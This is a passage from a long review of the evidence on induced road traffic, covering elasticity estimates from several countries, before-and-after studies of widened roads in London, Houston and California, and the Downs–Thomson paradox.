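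These diversion figures come from simple regressions, because the historical instruments can't predict how much ordinary main road a city has. The figures are therefore open to a bias that the instruments would remove. A city whose residents like to drive will have plenty of traffic on every kind of road and probably plenty of roads too, which would hide some of the diversion. This bias can be serious. Before allowing for population, 10 per cent more ordinary main road goes with 2.2 per cent more interstate traffic, and afterwards with about 1.3 per cent less. Better controls might reveal still more diversion.

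The same regressions give an elasticity of 1.04 for interstates inside urbanised areas and 0.83 for interstates in the less built-up parts of the same metropolitan areas. Crowding could plausibly explain the gap. The elasticity for other major urban roads is 0.82, but Duranton and Turner treat this result as only suggestive, partly because the official boundaries of urbanised areas moved outwards during the period and brought in more roads and traffic.

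### Higher estimates from Japan and Britain

Outside the United States, several elasticity estimates are well above one, including Hsu and Zhang's 1.24 to 1.34 for Japanese national expressways. The highest is 1.84, with a standard error of 0.12, which Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner (2024) found in *Highway traffic in Britain* using data on 218 travel-to-work areas between 2001 and 2020. They report that this is close to an earlier study's estimate for urban areas across Europe.

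Their instrument is the length of railway an area had in 1870, multiplied by the growth of the highway network in the rest of the country. An area that had a lot of railway then should get more highway when the country builds more, regardless of its own traffic.

Britain, unlike the United States, seems to have added road capacity where traffic was heavy. Areas with more traffic in 2001 gained more lanes over the following two decades. This pattern would make an elasticity estimated without the instrument suspect, but the instrumented estimate is even higher.

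The result is hard to accept at face value. The study records a 281 per cent increase in Glasgow's lane-kilometres, which at an elasticity of 1.84 would have multiplied the city's traffic almost twelve times. Garcia-López and colleagues also estimate that population rises by 0.72 per cent for each one per cent of added lanes, which would have multiplied Glasgow's population by more than two and a half. Neither happened, and traffic in Britain as a whole grew by 6 per cent in the 2000s and 18 per cent in the 2010s.

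The most likely explanation is that the preferred estimate mostly compares large areas with small ones. It controls for differences between regions but not for permanent differences between areas within a region, and it leaves out population because population and traffic may affect each other. Large areas had more railway in 1870 and have more highway, people and traffic today. This can't fully explain the result, because a simple regression that compares each area with its own past still gives 1.64. Changes in the records may explain some of the rest, since the total length of highway in Britain grew by only 2.1 per cent and widening alone is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled the lanes in one city.

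Garcia-López and colleagues conclude that drivers gain from new lanes. Population and employment grow by less than one per cent for each one per cent of new lanes, so they reason that demand does not rise enough to make driving slower than before. This reasoning about demand is sound in the simple model of cost and demand. But in that model, traffic can grow faster than capacity only if the number of trips people want to make at a given cost also does. Population and employment growth of 0.7 per cent can't produce traffic growth of 1.84 per cent. Either something else is raising demand a great deal, in which case driving may have become slower, or at least one of the estimates is wrong. Speed data would help to settle this, but they inferred the cost of driving without measuring speeds.

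### Why some estimates are much lower

Low elasticities often come from counting all roads together. Duranton and Turner report that local streets make up more than 70 per cent of road length in urban America but carry about 14 per cent of the traffic. Their figures imply that an average kilometre of urban interstate carries some eighty times as much traffic as an average kilometre of local street. Adding up all lane-kilometres gives a new cul-de-sac the same weight as a new motorway lane of equal length. If most of a city's new roads are on housing estates, the measured elasticity will be low even if every new motorway lane fills.

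Noland (2025), in *Measuring Induced Travel Elasticities associated with Local Roads from Trip Generation*, estimated how low the elasticity for local streets might be. He imagined a small estate with 4.32 lane-kilometres of new street, added up the driving residents would do within it on their way in and out, and compared the total with existing roads and traffic in each county of New Jersey and Maryland. The average elasticity is 0.10 if each household makes two trips a day, 0.24 if five, and 0.48 if ten.

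These figures are based on assumed trips rather than observed traffic. Noland assumes that all the residents are new to the region, which raises the elasticities, and leaves out their driving on other local streets, which lowers them. He also points out that researchers nearly always relate traffic on one type of road to the amount of that same type. This works for motorways, where the new traffic appears on the new lanes, but it works badly for a housing estate, because the residents do most of their driving elsewhere.

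One low estimate comes from simulating a single city instead of comparing many. *Does building highways reduce traffic congestion?* (Chang, Indra and Maiti, 2020) models Greater Los Angeles as 97 zones and a network of 696 road links. The simulated residents commute, choose between driving and other modes, and travel to other zones to shop. The number of shopping trips between two zones rises with the amount their residents spend in each other's zone. In the model, raising road capacity by one per cent increased total driving by 0.32 per cent.

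In this model, new roads affect traffic by changing how much people buy, how they travel and where they shop. The model does not include newcomers or long-distance trucks, which together supply between 24 and 50 per cent of new interstate traffic in Duranton and Turner's accounting. Leaving them out could lower the elasticity a good deal. The model also counts driving in the whole region, most of which is not on interstates. Its low elasticity is therefore compatible with interstate lanes that fill up almost completely.

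Unlike a statistical comparison, a simulation lets researchers change road capacity while holding everything else fixed, so any change in traffic must result from the change in capacity. But the researchers have to assume how readily people change their trips, and the answer can be no better than those assumptions. Transport planners rely on related models, and according to Manville, even people who work with them acknowledge that they tend to underestimate induced travel because they don't fully capture how faster roads affect people's choices.

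Manville also explains why older statistical studies gave lower figures than Duranton and Turner's. Some did not adequately account for why governments built roads, and others measured the change in traffic only along the improved road. He examines two studies that sceptics often cite and concludes that their methods are too dated to guide policy today.

### An average or a law?

Chang and colleagues used Duranton and Turner's data and instruments to test whether the same result holds everywhere, as the word "law" suggests. They estimated separate elasticities, rather than one for the average city, for cities with light and heavy traffic relative to what their size, geography and amount of interstate would predict. A city at the 10th percentile has less traffic than 90 per cent of comparable cities.

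| Position among comparable cities | Elasticity | Change in traffic per lane after 10% more interstate |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile (light traffic) | 1.45 | +4.4% |
| 25th percentile | 1.19 | +1.8% |
| Median | 0.92 | −0.8% |
| 75th percentile | 0.82 | −1.7% |
| 90th percentile (heavy traffic) | 0.80 | −1.9% |

If these figures are right, new lanes give a little relief to the cities that need it most. Chang and colleagues conclude that road building can reduce the number of badly congested cities without changing congestion in the typical city.

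The pattern is surprising, because crowding should make the response to a new lane stronger. Chang and colleagues argue that added capacity also makes places easier to reach, so people want to make more trips. They argue that this effect is greater in cities with light traffic, because people in very congested cities are still reluctant to drive after a road is widened.

The argument is plausible, but explaining an elasticity of 1.45 this way requires a large effect. On a fairly quiet road, where crowding alone would produce an elasticity of about 0.29, each 1 per cent of new capacity would also have to raise the number of trips people want to make by about 1.6 per cent. Some of the variation between cities may be statistical noise. When Chang and colleagues ranked cities by total traffic instead, the elasticity fell from 1.27 at the 10th percentile to 0.86 at the 75th. At the 90th it was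 −0.74, but that estimate is too imprecise to be useful.

The effect of new capacity on traffic may also have weakened over time. Duranton and Turner's instrumented estimates for single years, based on the railways and the 1947 plan, fall from 1.18 in 1983 to 1.13 in 1993 and 0.93 in 2003. The decline is small enough to be due to chance, but it could also mean that governments built the most useful highways first, so later ones attracted less traffic.

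An elasticity close to one is a well-supported average for interstates in American metropolitan areas at the end of the twentieth century. Individual cities probably vary around it, and the evidence for other roads and other countries is weaker, so "law" is too strong a word.

An average elasticity may be enough for practical purposes. California requires Caltrans, its transport department, to estimate the extra driving that highway expansions will cause. The usual tool is the NCST calculator, which assumes an elasticity of one for interstates. In effect, it assumes that a new lane will end up carrying as much traffic as the average existing one. Manville gives the example of 20 new lane-miles in the Riverside–San Bernardino area, for which the calculator predicts 100.9 million extra vehicle-miles a year, or nearly 14,000 vehicles a day on every new lane.

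When the association of local governments in southern California convened a panel on the subject in 2023, the academics were more receptive to this elasticity than the practitioners were. Manville, who chaired the discussions, sides with the academics. He compares the elasticity to the average effect of a vaccine. Some patients will respond differently, but a doctor needs a specific reason to assume that a particular patient will.

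The comparison is weaker if new projects differ systematically from old ones. Duranton and Turner's interstate data include entirely new routes, whereas governments now more often widen existing ones, which opens up few new places. Manville accepts that widening may have a different elasticity but notes that nobody has yet tested this properly.

California's assessments use elasticities of 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways, according to Caltrans' *Updated Estimates of Induced Travel Demand from Roadway Expansions* (2026). The department has commissioned research on whether the lower figure suits the state, how to treat bottlenecks such as bridges and tunnels, and how to exclude trucks. Duranton and Turner's accounting allows a rough estimate of the effect of excluding trucks. If interstate traffic rises by 10.3 per cent and trucks supply between 2.0 and 3.0 points of that,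 the remaining traffic grows by 8.4 to 9.6 per cent, which would put the elasticity for cars alone between about 0.84 and 0.96.

The area-wide method is less useful for smaller roads. In a 2025 review, Volker, Kim and Hernandez Rios found eight studies that included minor arterials, the lesser through roads of a city. Together, they suggest that these roads could induce proportionally about as much traffic as larger ones. But every study combined minor arterials with other roads, so none shows their effect alone. Volker and colleagues recommend case studies of individual expansions to fill this gap and similar ones for ramps and interchanges.

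## What happened on particular roads that were widened?

City-wide elasticities measure how much traffic new capacity creates, but not how long any increase in speed lasts. Popular accounts of the Lewis–Mogridge position often claim that the increase disappears within "months, if not weeks". To check that, researchers need records from before and after the work, for both the widened road and a similar, unchanged road nearby. They need speeds as well as traffic counts, since a wider road can carry many more cars and still be faster.

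### London: traffic counts without speeds

Westway, an elevated road with two or three lanes each way, opened in west London in July 1970. Pells (1989), in *User Response to New Road Capacity*, reviewed traffic counts from before and after the opening. Between May and the autumn of 1970, daily traffic in the corridor (Westway and the roads serving the same journeys) rose by 14 per cent, from 123,500 vehicles to 141,000. Traffic rose by 2 per cent in a control corridor around Finchley Road, another main route into central London.

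By then Westway carried 46,900 vehicles a day. Traffic in the whole corridor had grown by 17,500 vehicles a day, equal to 37 per cent of the traffic on the new road. The other 63 per cent had moved from neighbouring streets.

The corridor kept filling for about five years after the opening. In a second set of counts, its daily traffic was 94,900 vehicles just before the opening, 126,300 just after, 170,300 in 1975 and 177,800 in 1984. Traffic in the Finchley Road corridor rose from 102,800 to 112,900 over the whole period. The jump at the opening is 33 per cent in these counts and 14 per cent in the first set, although both supposedly describe the same corridor in the same months. They probably cover different streets, and if so, the result depends heavily on where the researchers drew the corridor's boundary.

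Traffic grew even more abruptly after the second Blackwall Tunnel opened under the Thames in east London in 1969. Within a year, the northbound morning peak flow through the tunnel rose from 1,287 to 2,648 vehicles an hour. The other three crossings in the corridor lost a total of 190 vehicles an hour, so traffic diverted from them can account for at most a seventh of the increase. Purnell analysed the London counts in 1985 and concluded that much of the additional traffic, especially in the peak, was entirely new.

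That conclusion seems too strong for the peak. Traffic at the tunnel rose by 42 per cent over a 12-hour day, less than half the rate in the morning peak, so many of the additional rush-hour drivers had probably already been crossing at times they liked less. The longer record still points to a good deal of new traffic. Between 1962 and 1972, daily traffic doubled in the Blackwall corridor and grew by 37 per cent in a control corridor around Kew Bridge. In the following decade, the two grew at similar rates, by 26 and 20 per cent respectively.

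The A316 in south-west London is a true widening, from two lanes each way to three, and it shows how much a control road can change the story. Traffic in its corridor grew by 84 per cent between 1971 and 1983. On the nearby M4 corridor it grew by 66 per cent, so roughly four fifths of the A316's growth might have happened anyway. The timing says more than the total:

| Period | A316 corridor | M4 corridor |
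|---|---|---|
| 1971–74 | +14% | +30% |
| 1974–77 | +45% | +14% |
| 1977–83 | +12% | +12% |

Traffic on the A316 corridor grew sharply once, around the time of the widening, and then grew at about the same rate as traffic on the neighbouring corridor. A new stretch of the M3 motorway opened at about the same time and also brought traffic to the A316, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth the widening caused.

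Another weakness of corridor counts, which Pells stresses, is that traffic that looks new may have come from roads outside the corridor where nobody was counting. The M62 motorway across the Pennines shows how large this error can be. In 1977 the M62 corridor carried 53 per cent more traffic than national trends would have predicted without the motorway, but the corridors to its north and south carried 25 and 49 per cent less. Across all three, traffic was only 8 per cent above the prediction.

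In July 1988, four months after the Rochester Way Relief Road opened in south-east London, researchers handed questionnaires to 770 drivers and got 184 back. Of the drivers who replied, 97 per cent had switched from another route. About a quarter had changed their time of travel, mostly to leave later, and a tenth made the trip more often than before. Nobody reported a new trip. Because three quarters of the drivers didn't reply, the exact shares are unreliable, but the answers suggest that early traffic on a new urban road consists largely of people who were already driving nearby.

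None of these counts includes speeds. They show that traffic can respond within months, which is only half of the popular claim.

### The Katy Freeway

The usual modern example is the Katy Freeway, the part of Interstate 10 that runs west from Houston. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Katy Freeway Reconstruction*, the freeway's builders designed it in the 1960s for about 80,000 vehicles a day. Forty years later it carried nearly three times as many and was congested for up to 11 hours a day. Texas spent $2.8 billion rebuilding it and finished in 2008, though the last lanes came fully into use in April 2009.

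*Katy Freeway* (Goodin, Benz and colleagues, 2013), an evaluation for the state transport department, describes a widening from seven main lanes to 12. Before the work, the freeway had three ordinary lanes each way and one reversible lane for buses and shared cars. Afterwards it had four ordinary lanes each way and, in the middle, two "managed" lanes each way, which shared cars use free at peak times and solo drivers pay to enter. Campaigners often call the result a 23-lane freeway, a figure that presumably includes frontage roads and ramps.

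The best-known statistic about the Katy Freeway is that some trips came to take 51 per cent longer. Streetsblog Chicago's *The 23 Lane Katy Freeway* (2015) traces it to Houston Tomorrow, a local research group that used records from Houston TranStar, the region's traffic monitoring centre. The peak trip from downtown out to Pin Oak, just past the suburb of Katy, took 46 minutes and 53 seconds in 2011 and 70 minutes and 27 seconds in 2014, which is an increase of 50 per cent rather than 51.

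Both dates fall after the widening, so the figure shows that the wider road got much slower between its third year and its sixth, but not whether the trip was slower than on the old road. Critics have sometimes blurred this distinction. Streetsblog USA's *Lobbyist Holds Up Spectacular Example of the Futility of Widening Highways* (2015), republished from the urban policy site City Observatory, says that rush-hour trips got shorter right after the opening. City Observatory's later article, *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion*, goes further and says that within three years of the expansion, commutes were "even longer than before", but it gives no travel times to support this.

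The original article's morning figures are also hard to believe. It reports that travel times rose from 2011 to 2014 by 23 minutes (55 per cent) in the afternoon and 25 minutes (30 per cent) in the morning. The afternoon figures are close to Houston Tomorrow's, but the morning ones imply a trip of 83 minutes in 2011, about twice the afternoon time on the same road.

Click2Houston's *Houston commute times quickly increasing* (2014), a local television station's comparison of TranStar times for 2011 and 2013 across the city, is the nearest thing to a control for the Katy's slowdown. Of 200 commutes, 85 per cent had become longer. The morning trip on the Katy took 13 minutes more, close to the increases of 11 or 12 minutes on five other routes. The evening trip took 19 minutes more, compared with six or seven on the other roads with a listed evening increase. The comparison is rough because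 the routes differ in length, but it suggests that the morning delay was part of a general Houston problem and that much of the evening delay was specific to the Katy.

Tim Lomax, a congestion researcher at Texas A&M, gave the station two explanations. The first was Houston's strong economy and the enormous population growth around Katy since 2011. The second was the widening itself, which he described as almost a case of "build it and they will come". Goodin and colleagues add that some drivers had switched from two parallel roads, US 290 and the Westpark toll road.

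The two sides disagree mainly about the growth of the suburb. Defenders of the project say that the extra people were coming anyway and that the old road would have been even slower. Swamplot's *Which Came First* (2016) reports the reply from Hertz, who wrote for City Observatory, that highways on the edge of a city create demand for housing near them, so the road helped produce the commuters who filled it. Both arguments are reasonable, and travel times on the Katy Freeway alone can't decide between them. Deciding would also require an estimate of how many people would have settled around Katy if Texas had not widened the road.

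The defenders also have some evidence that the road carries more than it used to. In Goodin and colleagues' figures, crashes on the 12-mile stretch fell from 1,037 a year in 2003–05 to 582 a year in 2010–11, while crashes per mile driven fell by 55 per cent. Together, these figures imply that driving on the stretch rose by roughly a quarter. Peak traffic in the managed lanes was double what the old reversible lane had carried. Buses, vanpools and motorcycles made up only 5 per cent of the vehicles in those lanes but carried between 25 and 30 per cent of the people.

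In 2004 the American Highway Users Alliance, a lobby group, ranked one Katy Freeway interchange as the second-worst bottleneck in the United States. In 2015 it called the widening a success because the road no longer appeared in its ranking. State figures partly support this. In Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Annual study ranks traffic on nearly 1800 road segments* (2014), the Katy was not among the five most congested roads in Texas but ranked third for truck delays.

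Some defenders don't accept that refilling counts against a road. In *Capacity Expansion and Induced Demand*, a post to a Houston discussion group, Tory (2026) compares the freeway to a new runway, which nobody would regret building just because it had filled up with flights.

### Four expansions in California

Wire loops under the surface of California's highways record how many vehicles pass and how fast they are going. Anderson, Davis and Safavi (2021), in *Estimating Induced Travel from Capacity Expansions on Congested Corridors*, used data from these loops to study four expansions that opened between 2010 and 2016. For each expansion, they compared weekday speeds and flows before and after the opening, adjusting for hour, day of the week and month. They then made the same comparison for a road in the same county that had gained no lanes and that drivers were unlikely to use on the same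 trip as the expanded road.

The first expansion was a fourth bore for the Caldecott Tunnel near Oakland, which gave two more lanes to drivers heading against the main commuter flow. The others added at least one carpool lane or, on Interstate 580, a lane that solo drivers could pay to use. The last column of the table, from Volker and Handy (2025), *Review of the Travel Demand Model Benchmarking Method*, is the percentage rise in traffic past the detectors, at all hours, divided by the percentage rise in lanes.

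| Road | Lanes in the direction studied | Rush-hour speed before (mph) | Change in speed (mph) | Change on the comparison road (mph) | Traffic response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caldecott Tunnel, eastbound morning | 2 to 4 | 38 | +27 | −5 to −2 | 0.15 |
| Interstate 215, San Bernardino | 3 to 5 | 30 | +33 | −2 to +3 | 0.33 |
| Interstate 580, east of Oakland | 4 to 5 | 31 | +21 | −6 to −3 | 0.70 |
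| Interstate 405, Orange County | 7 to 8 | 49 | +2 | 0 | 0.84 |

Three of the four roads became much faster at rush hour, while the comparison roads slowed down or barely changed. This is strong evidence that the new lanes caused the improvement. At the Caldecott Tunnel, traffic moved almost as fast as it would on an empty road.

The two largest expansions brought the biggest speed gains and the smallest traffic responses. A likely reason is that doubling the lanes at a bottleneck can remove the queue altogether, and after that, further capacity saves no time and attracts no extra traffic. Adding one lane in eight has much less effect. On Interstate 405, the new lane made the carpool lanes 4 to 5 miles an hour faster at rush hour, but the average speed across all lanes did not change measurably in the morning and rose by only 2 miles an hour in the afternoon.

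Interstate 215 shows why traffic counts are a poor guide to speed. Anderson and colleagues report that afternoon rush-hour traffic rose by 42 per cent, but they read that figure directly off a logarithmic scale, which understates large increases. The exact figure is 52 per cent. The number of lanes rose by 67 per cent, so the average lane carried about 9 per cent fewer vehicles than before. Judged by traffic counts alone, the road had very nearly filled up again, yet cars went twice as fast. When a road is close to its limit, a slightly lighter load can turn a crawl into free-flowing traffic.

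The traffic response is a count at one spot, so it includes drivers who changed route and does not measure how far anyone drove. A detector inside a jam also registers few cars, because they are hardly moving. When the jam clears, the count goes up even if the same people drive to work. This probably explains part of the 31 per cent rise in morning traffic on Interstate 580, where the detectors covered the ordinary lanes but not the new one. Outside the rush hours, traffic there rose by 18 per cent, but it also rose by 9 to 10 per cent on the comparison road, so about half of the increase may reflect growth in the county.

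### How long do the gains last?

Anderson and colleagues claim only to measure short-run, local effects, because over several years changes in jobs and population become hard to separate from the effect of the lanes. Their data still cover enough time to test the claim of "months, if not weeks". The results for Interstate 215 use data up to 2015, about five years after the lanes opened. Over that period, speeds averaged about 63 miles an hour in the afternoon rush and 67 outside it. If the old rush-hour speed of 30 had returned for even one of those years, drivers would have had to average about 70 in the rush hours of the other years, faster than traffic at quiet times. The detectors had gaps, so this is not conclusive, but the gain clearly lasted for years.

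The gain at the Caldecott Tunnel remained after about two years, and the average for Interstate 580 covers roughly three years. Drivers on both roads had satellite navigation, which David Metz suspected makes traffic converge on a new lane more quickly, but it did not eliminate the benefit on either road in that time.

On the Katy Freeway, the relief from congestion seems to have faded gradually. Goodin and colleagues found that average speeds in the afternoon peak fell fairly steadily from April 2009 to March 2012, in both the ordinary and the managed lanes. Speeds held up better in the managed lanes, which by 2012 saved their users about 14 minutes in the afternoon and five in the morning. The sharp increase in trip times that made the road famous came between the widened road's third and sixth years.

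The popular claim is right about traffic but, on this evidence, wrong about speed as a general rule. Westway and the Blackwall Tunnel gained traffic within months. In California and Houston, speed gains that were large to begin with lasted for years. Interstate 405 comes closest to "weeks", but its ordinary lanes gained almost no speed in the first place. The speed data cover only five roads, all American, and researchers chose the Californian ones partly because their detectors worked, so they are a poor basis for a typical figure.

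How long the relief lasts also depends on traffic growth that the new lanes did not cause. Suppose a city adds a third to a road's capacity and this background growth is 3 per cent a year. Even if the new lanes attract no extra traffic, the road will be as crowded as before in just under ten years. If induced traffic fills half of the new room straight away, the road will be that crowded in about four and a half years. With no background growth, the other half would stay free indefinitely. Background growth may explain a large part of the difference between San Bernardino, where traffic on the comparison road fell slightly after 2010, and Houston, where jobs and population were growing rapidly.

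## Can extra road capacity make everyone's journey slower?

Three of the four Californian roads became much faster when they gained lanes, and in the basic model of a single road, widening never makes a trip slower. Mogridge argued that widening can make trips slower where a railway serves the same journeys. Commuters switch between road and rail until both take equally long from door to door, and the railway gets worse as it loses passengers. A wider road that draws passengers from the railway can therefore slow everyone down, including the drivers.

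This is the Downs–Thomson paradox, named after Anthony Downs and J. M. Thomson. *Dynamic stability, traffic equilibrium and the law of peak-hour expressway congestion* (Brady, 1993) shows that Thomson's and Mogridge's analyses parallel Downs's and lead to the same conclusion. Transport researchers also call Mogridge's version, which compares door-to-door speeds, the "Mogridge conjecture".

### Ten thousand commuters

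Suppose 10,000 people travel to a city centre every morning and *n* thousand of them drive. The train takes 30 + n minutes from door to door, so it gets a minute slower for every thousand passengers it loses. The drive takes 10 + 6n minutes. If driving were quicker, some passengers would switch to it, and if the train were quicker, some drivers would switch back. The switching stops when the two times are equal:

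30 + n = 10 + 6n, so n = 4

Four thousand people drive, 6,000 take the train, and everyone's journey takes 34 minutes.

The city then widens the road by a fifth, which cuts the driving time to 10 + 5n. On the first morning the 4,000 drivers arrive in 30 minutes, four minutes faster than before. Some rail passengers notice and start to drive. The times are equal again when 30 + n = 10 + 5n, which gives n = 5. Now 5,000 people drive, and all 10,000 commuters take 35 minutes, a minute longer than before the road was widened.

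| Change | Drivers | Everyone's journey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 34 minutes |
| Road widened by a fifth | 5,000 | 35 minutes |
| Train made two minutes faster | 3,600 | 31.6 minutes |
| Both | 4,500 | 32.5 minutes |

Making the train two minutes faster saves everyone 2.4 minutes, because the extra passengers it attracts lead to slightly better service. Drivers save as much time as train passengers, even though the road is unchanged.

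In Mogridge's account, the train gets slower because it loses fares. Pells explains that a railway with a fixed subsidy has to cut services when its fare income falls, which sends more passengers to the road. If 6,000 passengers pay for a train every ten minutes, 5,000 pay for one every 12, so the average wait rises from five minutes to six, which accounts for the extra minute in the example.

### Which assumptions matter?

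The result depends mostly on how the railway responds to losing passengers. Suppose the train takes 34 minutes however many people use it. After the widening, passengers switch to driving until the drive also takes 34 minutes, which happens at 4,800 drivers. Nobody gains or loses any time, and traffic has grown by 20 per cent, as much as capacity. The proportional claim holds here because enough train passengers will switch as soon as driving gets slightly quicker.

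Now suppose the trains are so crowded that they speed up when people leave, and take 38 − n minutes. Everyone's journey takes 34 minutes at first, as before, but about 33 minutes and 20 seconds after the widening, so the wider road helps everyone, including the people still on the train.

Bly, Johnston and Webster, critics at Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory, thought the conditions for the paradox were unlikely to occur together. According to Pells, they accepted the mechanism in theory but said it required three conditions. Passengers would have to be very ready to switch between rail and road when fares changed, rail speeds would have to be very sensitive to passenger numbers, and fares would have to rise much faster than revenue fell. A government can also prevent the paradox by making up the lost fare revenue.

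How a service sets its fares also matters in newer theory. In *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (2025), commuters choose between their own cars and shared self-driving ones. The paradox can occur in this model when fares equal the average cost of a ride and many people use the shared cars, because each person who leaves the service makes it worse value for the rest.

The example also assumes that commuters care only about time, but surveys in Oslo and Copenhagen suggest otherwise. Wood reports that only 6 per cent of 253 commuters to central Oslo had no choice between car and public transport, so most could have switched. But the chance that someone drove fell only gradually as driving became slower relative to public transport. At the steepest point of the Oslo curve, it fell by 0.95 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the ratio of driving time to public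 transport time.

With that response included in the example, about 4,520 people drive after the widening instead of 5,000. The drive takes 32.6 minutes and the train 34.5, so drivers save nearly a minute and a half and rail passengers lose half a minute. The average journey gets slightly shorter. This calculation may understate the switching, because the Oslo researchers held car ownership and parking constant, and both can change over several years. Still, it suggests that extra road capacity can slow rail passengers' journeys much more easily than it can slow everyone's.

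Wood says that assuming a constant number of travellers is a serious error in the real world, though acceptable for explaining the idea. Even if the number could vary, the wider road in the original example would bring no benefit, because nobody who stayed at home when the trip took 34 minutes would make it when it took 35.

### Where could it happen?

Downs limited the argument to cities where most rush-hour commuters travel on trains that have their own tracks. Most American cities don't meet this condition, because nearly everyone already drives and there are few rail passengers who could switch to a new road.

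London meets this condition. Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament, reports that 68 per cent of commuters to central London in 1977 came by rail and 16 per cent by car. At those shares, if only 6 per cent of the rail commuters had switched to driving, the number of car commuters would have risen by a quarter.

The paradox applies less clearly to buses, because a bus in ordinary traffic gets some benefit from a faster road. But Wood points out that road schemes can also slow buses by making them wait longer to rejoin fast traffic, miss green lights timed for cars, and take detours to reach stops that a flyover would bypass.

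Switching from bus to car can lengthen journeys even when the two modes don't take equally long. In *Beyond predict and provide*, Goodwin gives an example in which 5 per cent of travellers move from bus to car. Car users then lose 5.5 minutes and bus users lose 6.2. The average loss over all travellers is only 4.8 minutes, presumably because the people who switched now use the faster mode.

### The evidence from London

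Mogridge's case rests on the similarity of door-to-door speeds by road and rail. According to Pells, the data cover about 26,000 journeys from London travel surveys of 1962, 1971–72 and 1981–82. Mogridge and colleagues grouped the morning journeys of 1981–82 by distance from the centre, in rings two kilometres wide. Across these rings, speeds by road, rail and Underground were strongly correlated.

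But each ring mixes commuters from every side of London. When the researcher Blase divided the city into 60-degree sectors, the close relationship no longer held, even after allowing for the smaller samples. This is a serious problem for the conjecture, because a commuter from the east chooses between the roads and railways of east London, so road and rail speeds should match most closely within a sector. Mogridge and colleagues nevertheless saw tentative support in the sector results.

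Other figures from Mogridge are more favourable. Wood reports that in six sectors of London over twenty years, the average journey by car took 92 per cent as long as the one by public transport, with a range of 84 to 102 per cent. If the trip takes 50 minutes by public transport, the drive takes between 42 and 51. These times are similar, but at the lower end the drive is eight minutes shorter, and a road scheme that saved commuters that much time would count as a great success.

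Mogridge found similar door-to-door times in Paris and six American cities, including New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Wood plotted 39 cities by public transport speed and car use, and found that all the cities Mogridge had studied lay close to one edge. Wood suspects that Mogridge was choosing a particular type of city.

Journey times by rail and car in London stayed similar after Mogridge's surveys. BikeBiz's *Bikes are best says government* reports that surveys of journeys in inner and central London in 1993, 1996 and 1999 all found this similarity, with bicycles fastest and buses slowest. People still took the buses, so not all commuters chose purely by time.

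Bly and colleagues offered several other reasons why road and rail speeds might match:

- **Engineers defend a minimum speed.** They add road capacity whenever traffic falls below it, which keeps speeds steady. Mogridge and colleagues replied that no planner would regard 12 miles an hour as a suitable target.
- **Catchment areas shift.** A faster railway attracts people who live further from its stations, and their longer trips to the station pull its average speed back down. Faster roads attract people from the railway in a similar way. On this account, car speeds may determine rail speeds instead of the reverse.
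- **People change jobs.** Better access to the centre persuades some people to take work there, which tends to stabilise travel times on both road and rail.

Bly and colleagues concluded that conventional models could explain Mogridge's observations without a new theory. In 1988 Mogridge and colleagues replied that none of the models they had examined could explain the equality.

Equal speeds can't settle this, because both sides predict them. Researchers would need to see one mode change and then measure the other.

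### Two tests in Lyon

The metro lines that made public transport faster in central Lyon nearly provided such a test. If the speed of public transport determined that of cars, driving should have become faster too, but in Clément's rough comparison it did not. The metro also allowed the city to give some street space to pedestrians, which may have offset the gain drivers would otherwise have seen.

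Clément then compared journeys within the Lyon area, using a household survey from the mid-1980s. For each of 16 links between districts, he calculated how much longer a trip took in the morning rush than later in the morning. If good public transport keeps roads clear, the rush hour should add less time on links with a metro.

On an average of Clément's figures, the rush hour added about 8 per cent to journey times on the five links where the metro was part of the trip and 32 per cent on the ten served only by bus. The remaining link had both kinds of service. There were exceptions, including a long metro link where the rush hour added 34 per cent and two short bus links where it added nothing.

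Clément's measure combines trips by car and by public transport. A metro runs about as fast at rush hour as at other times, so a link with many metro passengers can score well while its drivers are stuck in traffic. The worst bus links also ran between suburbs, where traffic and services differ in many other ways. Clément concluded only that the data gave no reason to reject the conjecture.

None of the London and Lyon studies followed a road through a widening and found that both drivers and rail passengers travelled more slowly afterwards. The claim that extra road capacity can slow everyone's journey therefore has a coherent mechanism and some circumstantial support, but no well-documented case from any city proves it.

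### Testing the paradox in a laboratory

Experiments avoid the problems of city data because experimenters can set how travel costs respond to the number of users. In *Traffic congestion*, Dechenaux, Mago and Razzolini (2013) asked participants to choose between a road that became more costly as more people used it and a metro that became less costly. The numbers choosing each were close to the theoretical prediction, although individuals continued to behave differently from one another. In a version of the game with two possible equilibria, participants had trouble coordinating, especially in large groups.

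*Downs-Thomson paradox and public transit capacity choice in the laboratory* describes an experiment in which an operator chooses how much public transport to provide. When the road had more capacity, participants switched to it and the whole group earned less, as the paradox predicts. However, reducing the road's capacity did not raise earnings. Operators provided more public transport capacity than the theory predicted. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Public Transit Capacity and Users' Choice*, an operator's best strategy was to provide as little as possible.

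These results show that people's choices can produce the paradox when public transport gets worse as it loses users, but they cannot show how much a real railway would cut its service. The operators were more generous than predicted, which is a small reason to expect a weaker effect outside the laboratory.

### Does better public transport speed up the roads?

Mogridge concluded that journeys in towns cannot get faster, for drivers or passengers, unless public transport improves. His sample calculations suggested that improving it could more than double average journey speeds in central London. Some politicians had reached a similar view by instinct. Clément mentions Pradel, a former mayor of Lyon, who supported the metro because it would get him to work faster by car.

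The fundamental law of road congestion implies that public transport will not relieve congestion, because other drivers take the place of anyone who switches to it. Duranton and Turner tested this by comparing interstate traffic with the number of large buses that American metropolitan areas ran at peak times.

Congested cities may buy more buses, so simply comparing cities with more and fewer buses could mislead. Duranton and Turner therefore used another historical instrument, the Democratic share of the 1972 presidential vote. Cities that voted more heavily Democratic tended to expand public transport in the 1970s and to keep it afterwards. They acknowledge that this instrument is weaker than the ones for roads, because Democratic cities may have adopted other policies that affected driving.

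Duranton and Turner's ten estimates imply that 10 per cent more buses changes interstate traffic by anywhere from a 0.8 per cent fall to a 2.1 per cent rise. Most of the estimates are close to zero, and seven are positive. Duranton and Turner conclude that they have no evidence that public transport affects the amount of driving.

This finding and Mogridge's argument can both be true, because they concern different services in different cities. The average American area had about 1.3 large peak-hour buses for every 10,000 people. Mogridge's remedy depends on door-to-door speed, and adding a few more buses to the same traffic gives drivers no faster alternative. Duranton and Turner could not test rail separately, because only 11 of their areas had any light rail in 1984. Adding train carriages to the count of buses made almost no difference, but this is a weak test because so few cities had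 rail.

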